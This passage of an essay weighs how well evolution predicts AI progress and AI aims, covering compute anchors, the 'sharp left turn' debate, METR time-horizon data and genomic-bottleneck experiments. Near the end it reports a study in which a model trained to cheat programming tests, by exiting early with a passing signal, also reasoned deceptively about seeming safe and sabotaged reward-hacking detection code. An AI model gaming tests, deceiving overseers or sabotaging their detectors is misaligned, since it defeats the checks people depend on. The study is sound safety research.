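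Yudkowsky objects that the number can't be used to predict dates, because AI uses computation so differently from evolution and because progress in AI depends on new methods. One of his examples is a program that plays Go at a professional level using only the techniques of 2006, but with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the system that beat the world's best players. He argues that extra hardware is a poor substitute for ideas that nobody has had yet. Alexander illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who tries to predict space travel by plotting the growing size of ships against the size of the Moon, an example that Ahuja and Schmidt repeat.

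Some of Yudkowsky's critics replied that computing power and ideas are not independent. Carl Shulman argued that cheaper hardware drives most improvements in software, because researchers find the best methods for a given amount of computation fairly soon after it becomes available. If so, a lack of ideas does not delay progress for long, and hardware trends are a reasonable guide to its pace.

A second complaint is that the ceiling is too high to be useful. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. In Cotra's calculation, the world's animals performed that much computation every two seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt remark that anyone who took the comparison literally would expect GPT-4 to be about as capable as a nematode.

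Karnofsky accepts much of this. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he says developers will almost certainly not build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra modelled. He uses her figures only to decide which forecasts would be surprising. If a developer in 2100 could afford as much computation as all animals in history performed, and researchers had spent 80 years improving their methods, he would find it hard to explain why transformative AI had still not been built. He put its probability at 50 per cent by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

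A ceiling on the computation needed for human-level AI can be useful even if it is loose. Suppose someone knows only that 10^23 FLOP is too little and that 10^41 is enough. If they spread their probability evenly over the 18 orders of magnitude in between, each gets about 5.6 per cent. If they raised the ceiling to 10^45, each would get 4.5 per cent, and at 10^60 each would get 2.7 per cent. An error of 19 orders of magnitude in the ceiling would therefore only roughly halve the probability they assign to the next tenfold increase in computation.

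The even spread is the weak point in this calculation. It applies evolution's ceiling to the requirements of neural networks, but that ceiling holds only for a search that works as well as evolution did. Networks trained by today's methods might stop improving below human level, however much computation they received. Evidence about how such networks improve with scale bears on that possibility more directly than evolutionary history does.

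### How the forecast has fared

Developers have produced a good deal of that evidence since 2020. Alexander's review draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check an update of Cotra's model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. The key quantity is effective computation, the raw amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7.

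Raw computation also happened to grow 3.6-fold each year. Spending and the price of hardware changed roughly as Cotra and Davidson had predicted, and longer training runs, which they had left out, added a little. Most of the error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve by about 30 per cent a year but which tripled each year. Because the errors compound, effective computation would grow about 600-fold in five years at the forecast rate, compared with about 140,000-fold at the actual rate.

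Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. In her chief source, the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because large groups of researchers could work directly on a narrow test like this one but not on a system nobody had yet built. Alexander thinks she should have assumed faster progress instead, because by the later years researchers had already found the easy improvements for AlexNet's task, while the hardest tasks still had plenty of room for improvement.

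When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, its median date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Cotra had already brought her own median forward to 2040 in 2022. Alexander concludes that her general approach held up well and that her headline date was wrong because of one badly estimated rate. He also gives Yudkowsky partial credit. The change of method that Yudkowsky expected has not arrived, but Yudkowsky also argued that even without it AI would come sooner than Cotra forecast, and most forecasters now agree.

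The largest training runs are still far below the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP. Their size has to be estimated because developers are secretive about it. OpenAI, for example, has not published the amount of computation behind GPT-4. Growth of 3.6 times a year from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 would give about 4 × 10^26 FLOP by late 2026. The same growth from GPT-4 in 2023 would give about 3 × 10^27. Both estimates are about 14 orders of magnitude below the anchor and about 18 below the energy-based ceiling of 10^45.

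Cotra defined her anchors in terms of the algorithms of 2020, so a fair comparison should also count later gains in efficiency. Efficiency that triples every year for six years adds nearly three orders of magnitude, which leaves a gap of about 11 orders of magnitude. If computation and efficiency together grow 10.7 times a year, developers would close that gap in the late 2030s. Computation alone, growing 3.6 times a year, would not reach 10^41 until the early 2050s. Both dates assume that growth continues at its recent pace, which depends partly on how much computers can still physically improve. The earlier date also assumes that efficiency gains measured on language models would carry over to a search like evolution's.

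Models that can do difficult mathematics took roughly a hundred-trillionth of 10^41 FLOP to train. This is strong evidence against treating 10^41 FLOP as the amount of computation advanced AI is likely to need. The models needed so much less partly because they learned from human writing, which developers can keep using.

The gap does not measure the distance to human-level AI, because the ceiling would be correct whether developers needed ten times the computation they use now or ten billion times. Only a search as good as evolution's that used the full amount of computation and still failed could show that the ceiling was too low. At the present rate of growth, nobody will be able to run that test for at least a decade.

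## The view that human evolution foretells how AI will develop

The total computation that evolution used can't show whether ability rises steadily or jumps near the end. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI's ability to jump, citing the change from ape to human, when brains changed modestly and power over the world grew enormously. They also use human evolution to argue that AI systems may not end up with the aims their developers intended, which is a separate claim with separate evidence.

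### The sharp left turn

A modern human's brain is a little over three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but the difference in what the two species can do is far larger. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), compares animals by airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. Each measure rises sharply once humans arrive with their machines. He expects AI's abilities to rise in the same way and calls this the "sharp left turn".

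People reached the Moon without many generations of natural selection for rocket engineering, because brains that had evolved for other purposes were general enough for the task. Soares thinks some developer will similarly train an AI that handles unfamiliar situations well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most skilled feats.

Soares also expects this because very different tasks reward the same lessons about how to think accurately, much as sums about apples and sums about sheep obey the same arithmetic. Training on any of these tasks pushes a system towards the same general methods, which he compares to a well that the system slides into. He doesn't mean that the AI would rewrite its own code, though that could happen too. Humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

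Yudkowsky argues from genetics that some small changes to the design of a mind widen its abilities enormously, and that AI developers could come across one. He reasons that natural selection alters a genome slowly, so the roughly 300,000 generations since the human and chimpanzee lines split can have added only a limited number of useful changes. Yet those changes made possible metallurgy, chemistry and nuclear engineering, which none of our ancestors had practised.

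### Learning that died with the animal

Pope agrees that human abilities jumped, but he thinks the cause has no counterpart in AI training. He begins with what happens in an ordinary animal species:

1. The animals of one generation learn throughout their lives.
2. They die, and what their brains learned disappears with them.
3. Natural selection slightly changes which genes are common.
4. The next generation starts learning from the beginning.

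Only the third step carries anything forward, and it is very slow. Culture gave humans a second and much faster channel.

Pope estimates how much that mattered. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning enters the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. The calculation treats an update in a brain and a generation of selection as equal steps, which they are not. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, culture would still advance about a hundred times as fast as genes.

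On this account, human abilities grew rapidly because an immense amount of learning had been going to waste. For AI abilities to grow rapidly for the same reason, a developer would have to build a system that learns within a larger training process, devote about a billion times as much effort to the inner learning as to the outer process, and delete nearly all the results after each round. Nobody trains AI like that because it would be extremely inefficient. Pope cites model-agnostic meta-learning, a technique that used 10 to 40 times as much computation for its inner learning as for the rest. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner learning.

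Developers do discard some learning, since they usually train each new model from scratch. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before, so the earlier work is a small part of the total. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used about 11 per cent as much as the newest. Saving that work would help a little, but it would not recover a billionfold amount of wasted learning.

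Culture also needs explaining, however. Other animals learn from one another too, but their techniques have not accumulated as ours have, so something about our ancestors must have changed first. The change may have been small. If a learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the first failure comes on average at the tenth copy. At 95 per cent it comes at the twentieth, so a modest gain in accuracy doubles how long a skill survives and can be improved. Yudkowsky and Pope could therefore both be right about the past, if a modest change in brains let learning accumulate and that accumulation produced most of the later gains in human ability. For AI, the question is whether today's systems still lack a comparable ability.

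The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that science and culture need people to produce and share ideas, pick out the good ones, and build on them. Pope's account concentrates on the sharing, which language models already do well because they train on so much human writing. Byrnes thinks the other two matter at least as much. A group of mathematicians could spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell which ideas make sense and build on them. The models of early 2025 could do this only to a very limited degree. What they worked out in a conversation did not change their weights, and developers had reliable automatic checks of success only in fields such as chess, programming and formal mathematics.

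Pope allows that AI's abilities could rise rapidly by other routes. AI systems might contribute more to AI research than people do, or they might seek out new training data much faster than human scientists could gather it. He expects either to cause a smaller jump than culture did, and one that is easier to study as it happens. Byrnes objects that data is a poor measure of progress. In any science, some researchers have learned far more than others from the same number of measurements, because they had better ideas about what to measure and what the results meant.

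AI systems have proved long-open conjectures since Byrnes wrote, but in mathematics a program can check the answers during training. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which is closer to the ability he has in mind, and the models struggled to design workable experiments and to recognise the important findings. If an AI acquired that judgement in every field, Byrnes would expect it to go far beyond existing human knowledge. He would bet that the transition would be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years. He also agrees with Pope that natural selection is too unlike AI training to settle the matter.

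### Selection for something other than technology

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who has debated these questions with Yudkowsky, explains the jump differently. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and bred, and inventing things did little to help them do either. Selection also acted mainly on individuals, so an ape that taught its neighbours a useful skill might gain almost nothing, even if the whole group benefited. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at technology could therefore fail to spread for millions of years, until circumstances changed and selection began to favour them.

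Christiano concludes that selection tends to steadily improve whatever it selects for, while everything else can change abruptly. AI companies select directly for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise without a sudden leap, and weaker systems to transform the world before much stronger ones arrive.

His "slow" version is still very fast. World output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, while at 3 per cent it takes about 23 years.

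Yudkowsky replies that even if natural selection favoured technology very little, a limited set of genetic changes still turned an ape into a species capable of it, so some steps in the design of minds must bring a wide range of abilities at once. He also argues that a system can have most of the technical ingredients without a corresponding share of the effects. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain, but they can't build spacecraft that get even a tenth of the way to the Moon. He says AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go although it added only a little to earlier AI technology. He expects economic growth to look fairly ordinary until a far more powerful AI appears, partly because regulation and reluctance will keep weaker systems from changing much.

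That reply shows that such a step exists, but a very large jump also requires developers to leave the step untried until everything else is ready, and the reply does not show that they will. Christiano's account has a weak point too, because it assumes that developers will find simple improvements promptly. If they overlooked one for several years while computers got faster, finding it could produce the kind of leap he considers unlikely.

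### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The best-known record of AI's progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, where a task's length is the time it takes a human expert. Its staff give a model many tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They fit a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which that chance is 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the model's "time horizon". The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the time the model spends on them, which is usually several times shorter than the expert's.

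The following estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used 228 tasks.

| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The figures have wide margins of error, with METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 being about 3 to 12 hours. The trend has since continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week.

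From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. For models released since 2023, METR found a doubling time of 131 days, or roughly sevenfold growth a year. For those released since 2024, it was 89 days, or about seventeenfold growth a year. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* put the rate at tenfold a year and predicted that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. The rate had not clearly slowed by November 2026, when, according to Faisal, the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, which is also tenfold a year.

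Outside checks support the trend more than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the calculation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

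However, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The models in the table made most of the easier gains between 2023 and early 2025, then made harder ones in less time. Progress in 2025 may therefore have sped up even more than the doubling times suggest.

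Christiano and Pope would predict a curve like this one, which climbs quickly but without a break. A sharp left turn should appear as one model far above the trend, with new abilities in many fields at once, including fields its developers had not trained it for. In the table, each 2025 model differs from the one before it by a factor of two or less. METR also tried fitting a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, to the models released up to March 2025, but an exponential fit the data much better.

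Soares could answer that the sharp left turn has not happened yet, and that a chart of animal abilities would also have looked smooth until people appeared. He admits that people who doubt his view now are liable to go on doubting it until it's too late. He also says he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he does not specify the thresholds. The smooth curve is therefore evidence against an imminent jump by the route he describes, but only weak evidence about a later one.

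The measurements might also miss the start of a jump. In May 2026 METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable, because it had too few tasks long enough to test the best models. The November update added longer tasks. All the tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers a program can score. Faisal reports that no model in the update met the standard on work requiring judgement, which fits Byrnes's view of what is missing.

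Anthropic has reported a steeper change in its own work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an estimate of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude leads. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. People had some involvement in all of the measured work.

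To produce the estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was. Anthropic is therefore relying on its own model to judge that model's contribution.

The way of counting exaggerates the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months. A task counts only when Claude does enough to be leading it. If Claude's share of many tasks rises gradually from just under that level to just over it, the total rises sharply even though no single ability has changed much. By August Claude was already at least collaborating on more than 90 per cent of the work, so many tasks may have been close to that level.

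The figure also concerns a different process from the one Soares infers from human evolution. He accepts that AI improving AI could cause a sharp left turn, but his argument from apes and people does not depend on that. Pope names AI's contribution to AI research as one of his two routes to rapid progress. If progress now accelerates because AI does the research, it will confirm Pope's exception and have little to do with the ape-to-human precedent.

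It is harder to say how much faster that research is going. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people spent eight hours making a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a large gain from one model to another, but the experiment covered only a single well-defined task.

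Christiano's economic test is still open, since world output has not yet doubled within four years, let alone one. So far, growth in AI's measured abilities favours Christiano and Pope. The lack of an economic transformation fits what Yudkowsky expected, but it fits equally well with a transformation that has yet to begin.

### Contraception and the aims of AI

Soares thinks a sharp left turn would also expose flaws in AI systems' aims. Natural selection favoured reproduction throughout our ancestry, and it left people with a liking for sex and good food. Our ancestors could not reason about reproductive success, and once people could, they invented contraception instead of adopting reproductive success as their goal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training may likewise fail to give an AI the aims that training rewards, and that this failure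 may become visible only when the AI is capable enough to act on its own aims in new ways.

In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky argues that further training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they make its predictions fail. He sees nothing comparable to correct an aim its developers didn't intend, if the AI behaves well during training. Soares similarly compares good methods of thinking to a well that systems slide into, and argues that nothing as strong pulls their aims towards the ones developers prefer.

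Critics dispute the example. Most people want there to be future generations much like themselves, and the industrial civilisation that produced modern contraception also supported an enormous rise in population. Stronger reproductive urges might have left our ancestors less time for other things that helped children survive. On this view, people are only partly at odds with what selection favoured. That weakens the claim of total failure, but people plainly don't pursue reproduction as their main goal, since, as Byrnes points out, they would then bid their life savings for the chance to become sperm donors.

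A more serious objection is that natural selection changes genomes, and a genome can only bias how a brain grows and learns. It would be extremely hard for a genome to make every person want something as abstract as reproductive success, whatever their upbringing. AI developers directly change the weights of the network they will use, so natural selection's failure to do this is poor evidence that developers will fail to give an AI the aims they intend. Pope adds that each person learns their aims afresh rather than carrying them over from the ancestral environment, so an ancient hunter and a modern city-dweller are more like two training runs on different data than one trained system in two settings.

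Byrnes accepts much of this and tries to defend the conclusion without relying on natural selection. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designed human beings 100,000 years ago. She wanted them to reproduce successfully, so she gave them a powerful ability to learn, along with drives such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She tested the design in Africa and it worked. When she came back in 2025, she found ice cream, video games, hormonal birth control and drugs that suppress the appetite she had given them. Humans had built a world she never tested them in, and their drives led to behaviour she would not have foreseen.

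The story answers the objection about genomes, because Ev, like an AI developer, deliberately chose the learning method and the rewards. It also answers Pope in part, since an AI that kept learning and inventing would change its own circumstances as people did. But Ev left her creatures alone for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers can test a system repeatedly, examine its workings and intervene while it runs. Byrnes considers this difference important, though he doubts that people could follow every step of an AI that kept discovering new things.

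Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that training differs from natural selection. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, they argue that some of the differences make an AI less likely to have good aims. Early humans benefited from seeming friendly, and because a small genome could not hold a complete guide to faking it, a simple solution was genes that made people genuinely friendly. A network trained by gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so it could learn to sound friendly without becoming friendly.

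Defenders of the argument also say that evolution only illustrates it. They argue that a network's good performance in training does not determine how it will behave elsewhere, because many different networks would have performed equally well. Critics accept the weaker claim that selection can produce creatures whose goals differ from what it selected for. They deny that human evolution shows how often this will happen in AI, and note that researchers can now study trained models directly.

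### Dogs as a better comparison

Some critics consider selective breeding a closer analogy to AI training than natural selection. No one directs natural selection, but a breeder decides which animals reproduce and what surroundings they live in, much as AI developers choose the training text and the behaviour they reward. It is fair to judge dogs by how well they suit the people who bred them, and by that standard they mostly do very well. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face raises their levels of oxytocin, a hormone linked to bonding. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression.

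Gradient descent might do even better than breeding, because it adjusts every weight in response to each batch of examples, while breeders have to wait for a useful variation to appear. A language model can also represent ideas such as "what people want from a companion", which no dog's genome encodes.

However, friendly behaviour at a dog's level of ability offers limited reassurance about a far more capable system. Even supporters of the comparison worry that superintelligent dogs might decide to replace us with more devoted owners. A system can also understand an aim without having it. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a model can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. Breeding also produces unintended traits, as when breeders selected bulldogs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe.

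Anthropic tested for side effects of this kind in a November 2025 study of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early with a signal that the tests had passed. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that they knew could be cheated in this way.

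When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways no one had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained deceptive reasoning about appearing safe. When they had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. These results show that rewarding one narrow behaviour can change a model's conduct much more widely, but the researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary models.

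The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Training rewarded the same behaviour both times, so the wider effects depended on how the instructions presented that behaviour. Nobody could have learned this from the history of contraception or dog breeding, because neither involves telling an animal what its behaviour means.

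## The view that evolution is the wrong model for AI training

Contraception and dog breeding are useful precedents for AI only if training a network resembles selection. Natural selection and learning during its lifetime both shape an animal's brain, and AI models go through two stages, training and in-context learning. Researchers disagree about which stage corresponds to which process, and some think neither does.

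### Four ways to match training with biology

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman compares gradient descent to evolution and in-context learning to learning within a lifetime. He starts with the ways training looks unlike human learning. Training uses several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever sees. Adding a skill by further training takes a large dataset, while a person may need only an explanation or a few examples. A network can also suddenly lose one skill while gaining another, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Training resembles evolution in these respects, since evolution is also slow and wasteful, and species lose old abilities. Within a conversation, a model learns more like a person does, quickly and from few examples.

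Steven Byrnes argued for a different analogy in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), using the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, learning within a lifetime corresponds to running that code, and an adult's way of thinking corresponds to the trained player. The engineers take the place of evolution, since they choose the learning method, the network's architecture (how its parts connect) and settings such as the number of layers. They sometimes automate the search for good settings, but that search adjusts only a handful of numbers in a design people already understand.

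The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, thinks training has to do what both evolution and lifetime learning do for an animal, because a network starts with random weights, unlike a newborn animal's brain. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning", the term for training on examples that come with correct answers.

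Karpathy (2025) argues in *Animals vs Ghosts* that neither process fits AI training, because models imitate human documents. He calls the models "ghosts", imperfect replicas of humanity with a lot of engineering on top.

| Position | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of a lifetime's learning |
|---|---|---|
| Buckman | Training | Learning within a conversation |
| Byrnes | Engineers' choice of learning method, architecture and settings | Training |
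| Zador | Training | Training |
| Karpathy | None, though pretraining is a rough substitute | None, since models imitate human records |

### Who designs the learner

Byrnes argues against the idea that a future automated search will design a thinking machine from scratch while its developers have little idea how the machine works. He points out that people invented all the well-known learning algorithms themselves. In his view, automated search makes sense when a program needs little computation and is too complicated to write by hand. A program that recognises trucks in photographs fits this description, because it runs in a fraction of a second and has to handle a huge variety of shapes and colours. Learning algorithms are poor candidates because they rest on a few general principles and a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. A search that started afresh after every change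 would therefore complete very few trials.

Byrnes found it harder to dismiss the case where training produces a model that already knows a great deal and can also keep extending its knowledge without further training. The comparison with evolution might then hold, and GPT-3 already did part of this. He had two doubts. A model that knows the answers has less need to learn, so rewarding good answers may fill it with facts without making it a good learner. Developers would also be solving the same hard problem twice, first with the training method they designed and then with a learning method that nobody designed.

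Developments since 2021 partly support each side. People still design the architecture and the training method, as Byrnes expected. But training also produces learning procedures that nobody wrote. Karpathy told Patel about an experiment in which researchers trained a network on sets of points on a line. The network learned to work out the line from a few points, and its weights contained something resembling gradient descent. Karpathy concludes only that in-context learning may work this way. Models can now also finish software tasks that take an expert about a working week, without any change to their weights. That is closer to Buckman's picture than Byrnes thought likely, although what a model works out is lost at the end of a session unless someone saves it as text.

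### The genomic bottleneck

The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four chemical bases. Two bits are enough to store a letter, so the genome holds at most six billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Patel's figure of three gigabytes is the space needed to store each letter as a full byte.

Zador compares this with the brain's wiring. Picking out one neuron from 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a list of where 10^14 synapses lead would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. At 16 bits per weight, the Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes, which is nearly 190 times the size of the genome but about 1/3,300 the size of the list of synapses.

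These figures measure storage space, not knowledge. Byrnes concedes that 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store no information. Still, the comparison is awkward for Buckman, who himself points out that a model's weights take up more space than human DNA and that a model starts a conversation far more capable than a newborn baby. Patel drew the distinction more sharply in his interview with Karpathy, saying that evolution gives people a way to find knowledge, whereas pretraining also supplies the knowledge.

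Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain the "genomic bottleneck". It hardly affects the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and a genome over two thousand times larger than needed to store a full table of their connections. A mammal's genome is too small to store such a table, so it has to encode wiring rules instead. The simple rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size, but a grid can't produce behaviour such as building a web or fearing foxes.

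Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether compact rules could also pass on skills. They gave each neuron in a network a label made of binary digits. A second, much smaller network, which played the part of the genome, took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. The researchers then repeated a cycle:

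1. Train the large network briefly on its task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large one's weights as well as it can.
3. Use the small network's version of the weights as the large network's new starting point.

After 500 cycles on handwritten digits, the small network, with 1,973 parameters, could generate a network with 636,010, a 322-fold compression. The generated network read 94 per cent of unfamiliar digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 98 per cent for full training and 10 per cent for guessing. At 1,038-fold compression, it still scored 79 per cent. A larger network that sorted photographs into ten categories scored 76 per cent after 92-fold compression and 89 per cent when fully trained. On the video game BeamRider, initial performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

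The skills did not always carry over to other tasks. The network generated for photographs started ahead of a random one but then learned no faster. A network generated for digits was slightly slower than a random one to learn to recognise clothes, apparently because it had to unlearn the digits first. Compression did help networks control a simulated cheetah. Networks that started from random weights often learned to move it by tumbling on its head or gliding on its back, while those generated from a genome 4.9 times smaller made it run normally. They also adapted much faster than an uncompressed network when the researchers raised gravity by half. The follow-up *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that generated networks solved two further kinds of task more efficiently and coped better as the tasks became more complex.

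These experiments can't show that natural selection would find such rules. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent at both levels and copied what the large network had learned back into its genome, which animals cannot do. Their best compression also falls far short of the 600,000-fold reduction needed for the human brain. But the experiments show that a genome too small to list a brain's connections can still pass on a good deal of skill, so Patel distinguishes too sharply between a way of learning and the knowledge itself.

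### Animals that walk soon after birth

Karpathy's zebra is a real case of inherited skill. Among similar animals, wild bison calves take an average of 11 minutes to stand, and reindeer calves take 10 to 40 minutes, according to *Understanding Behavioural Development of Calves in Natural Settings to Inform Calf Management*. No learning method that began with random movements could work so quickly. Zador gives an even clearer example. Related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like their biological parents'.

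However, comparing animals from birth is misleading. *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* explains that a mammal's adult brain size predicts quite accurately when it will take its first step. Sheep and elk can walk almost immediately after birth because they spend longer in the womb, and their brains mature no faster than those of other mammals. So the fact that babies take longer to walk is not evidence that people inherit less than sheep do.

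Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, add that a human newborn's brain is not especially immature compared with other species'. They propose that babies spend their helpless months building a general model of the world, much as a language model does in pretraining, and that later learning depends on it. This supports Byrnes's comparison of training to a lifetime. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* also supports it, reporting that networks trained without labels can solve the same object-recognition tasks as newborn chicks. Some abilities that look inherited may need only a little experience and a suitable way of learning from it.

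Byrnes accepts that animals inherit impressive instincts but denies that these are knowledge, by which he means a web of concepts that an animal can use to predict and plan. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replies that evolution passes on a lot of knowledge, or at least the seeds of it, in remarkably few bits. Rats show how both could be right. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but each rat has to learn what its own map contains. Either way, an animal starts life with a structured brain, unlike a model that starts training from random weights.

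### How much data a child and a model need

That structure could help explain why children need so little data. A child who heard two words a second for 12 hours a day would hear about 315 million words by the age of ten, far more than any real child hears. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times that number.

The gap is similar for images. Zador cites a system that learned to answer questions about pictures from more than 10 million labelled examples. To match that in a year, a child would have to ask a question and get an answer every three seconds, day and night.

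Children also see, hear and touch things all day, mostly without labels, so counting only words or answers understates their data. Zador thinks they may have powerful ways of learning from this unlabelled experience. He also points to their inheritance, which reflects the lives of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. If those animals' experience is included, a child draws on far more than any model. But the genome holds only 0.75 gigabytes, so children probably inherit mostly good wiring and good ways of learning, and few particular facts.

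Pretraining compresses its data heavily too. Patel calculates that the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits for each token it trained on. During a conversation it holds about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago, and the conversation to working memory. This fits Buckman's analogy, in which the slow stage keeps a summary and the fast stage keeps the detail. Mowshowitz doubts that the compression is that large, since most tokens contain little that is new. He thinks the important difference between people and models is how much they learn from each example.

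### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks AI should be more like an animal and that large language models are the wrong approach. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what would happen if it acted. It has no goal in the outside world, so nothing in its ordinary use shows whether it said the right thing. An animal learns throughout its life by trying things and seeing what happens. Sutton believes that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language "a small veneer on the surface".

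Richard Sutton's view has some historical support. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that make better use of growing computing power. For example, AlphaGo first learned from human games of Go, and AlphaZero later beat it without learning from any human games.

Patel objected that people imitate too. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting, which involves so many steps that nobody could reason them all out, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. Patel also pointed out that language models trained further with reinforcement learning had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves. AI has since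 proved long-open conjectures, which strengthens Patel's point about mathematics but does not refute Sutton's reply.

Karpathy agrees that language models depend on human material at every stage, but he doubts that there is an alternative without such help. Go is a small, closed world, and a squirrel is born with a brain that evolution has already prepared. A newborn zebra that had to learn by twitching its muscles at random would not get far. An artificial network also needs a sensible starting point for its billions of weights, and since "we are not going to re-run evolution", developers get one by training on internet documents. He calls this pretraining "crappy evolution" because it provides a starting point that reinforcement learning can build on.

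Sutton also says that supervised learning does not happen in nature. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild argues in *The New Associationism* (2026) that this is true only in a narrow sense. Nature provides no labelled examples, but on one influential theory the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and corrects itself when it is wrong. What it actually senses then serves as the right answer, as the next word does for a language model.

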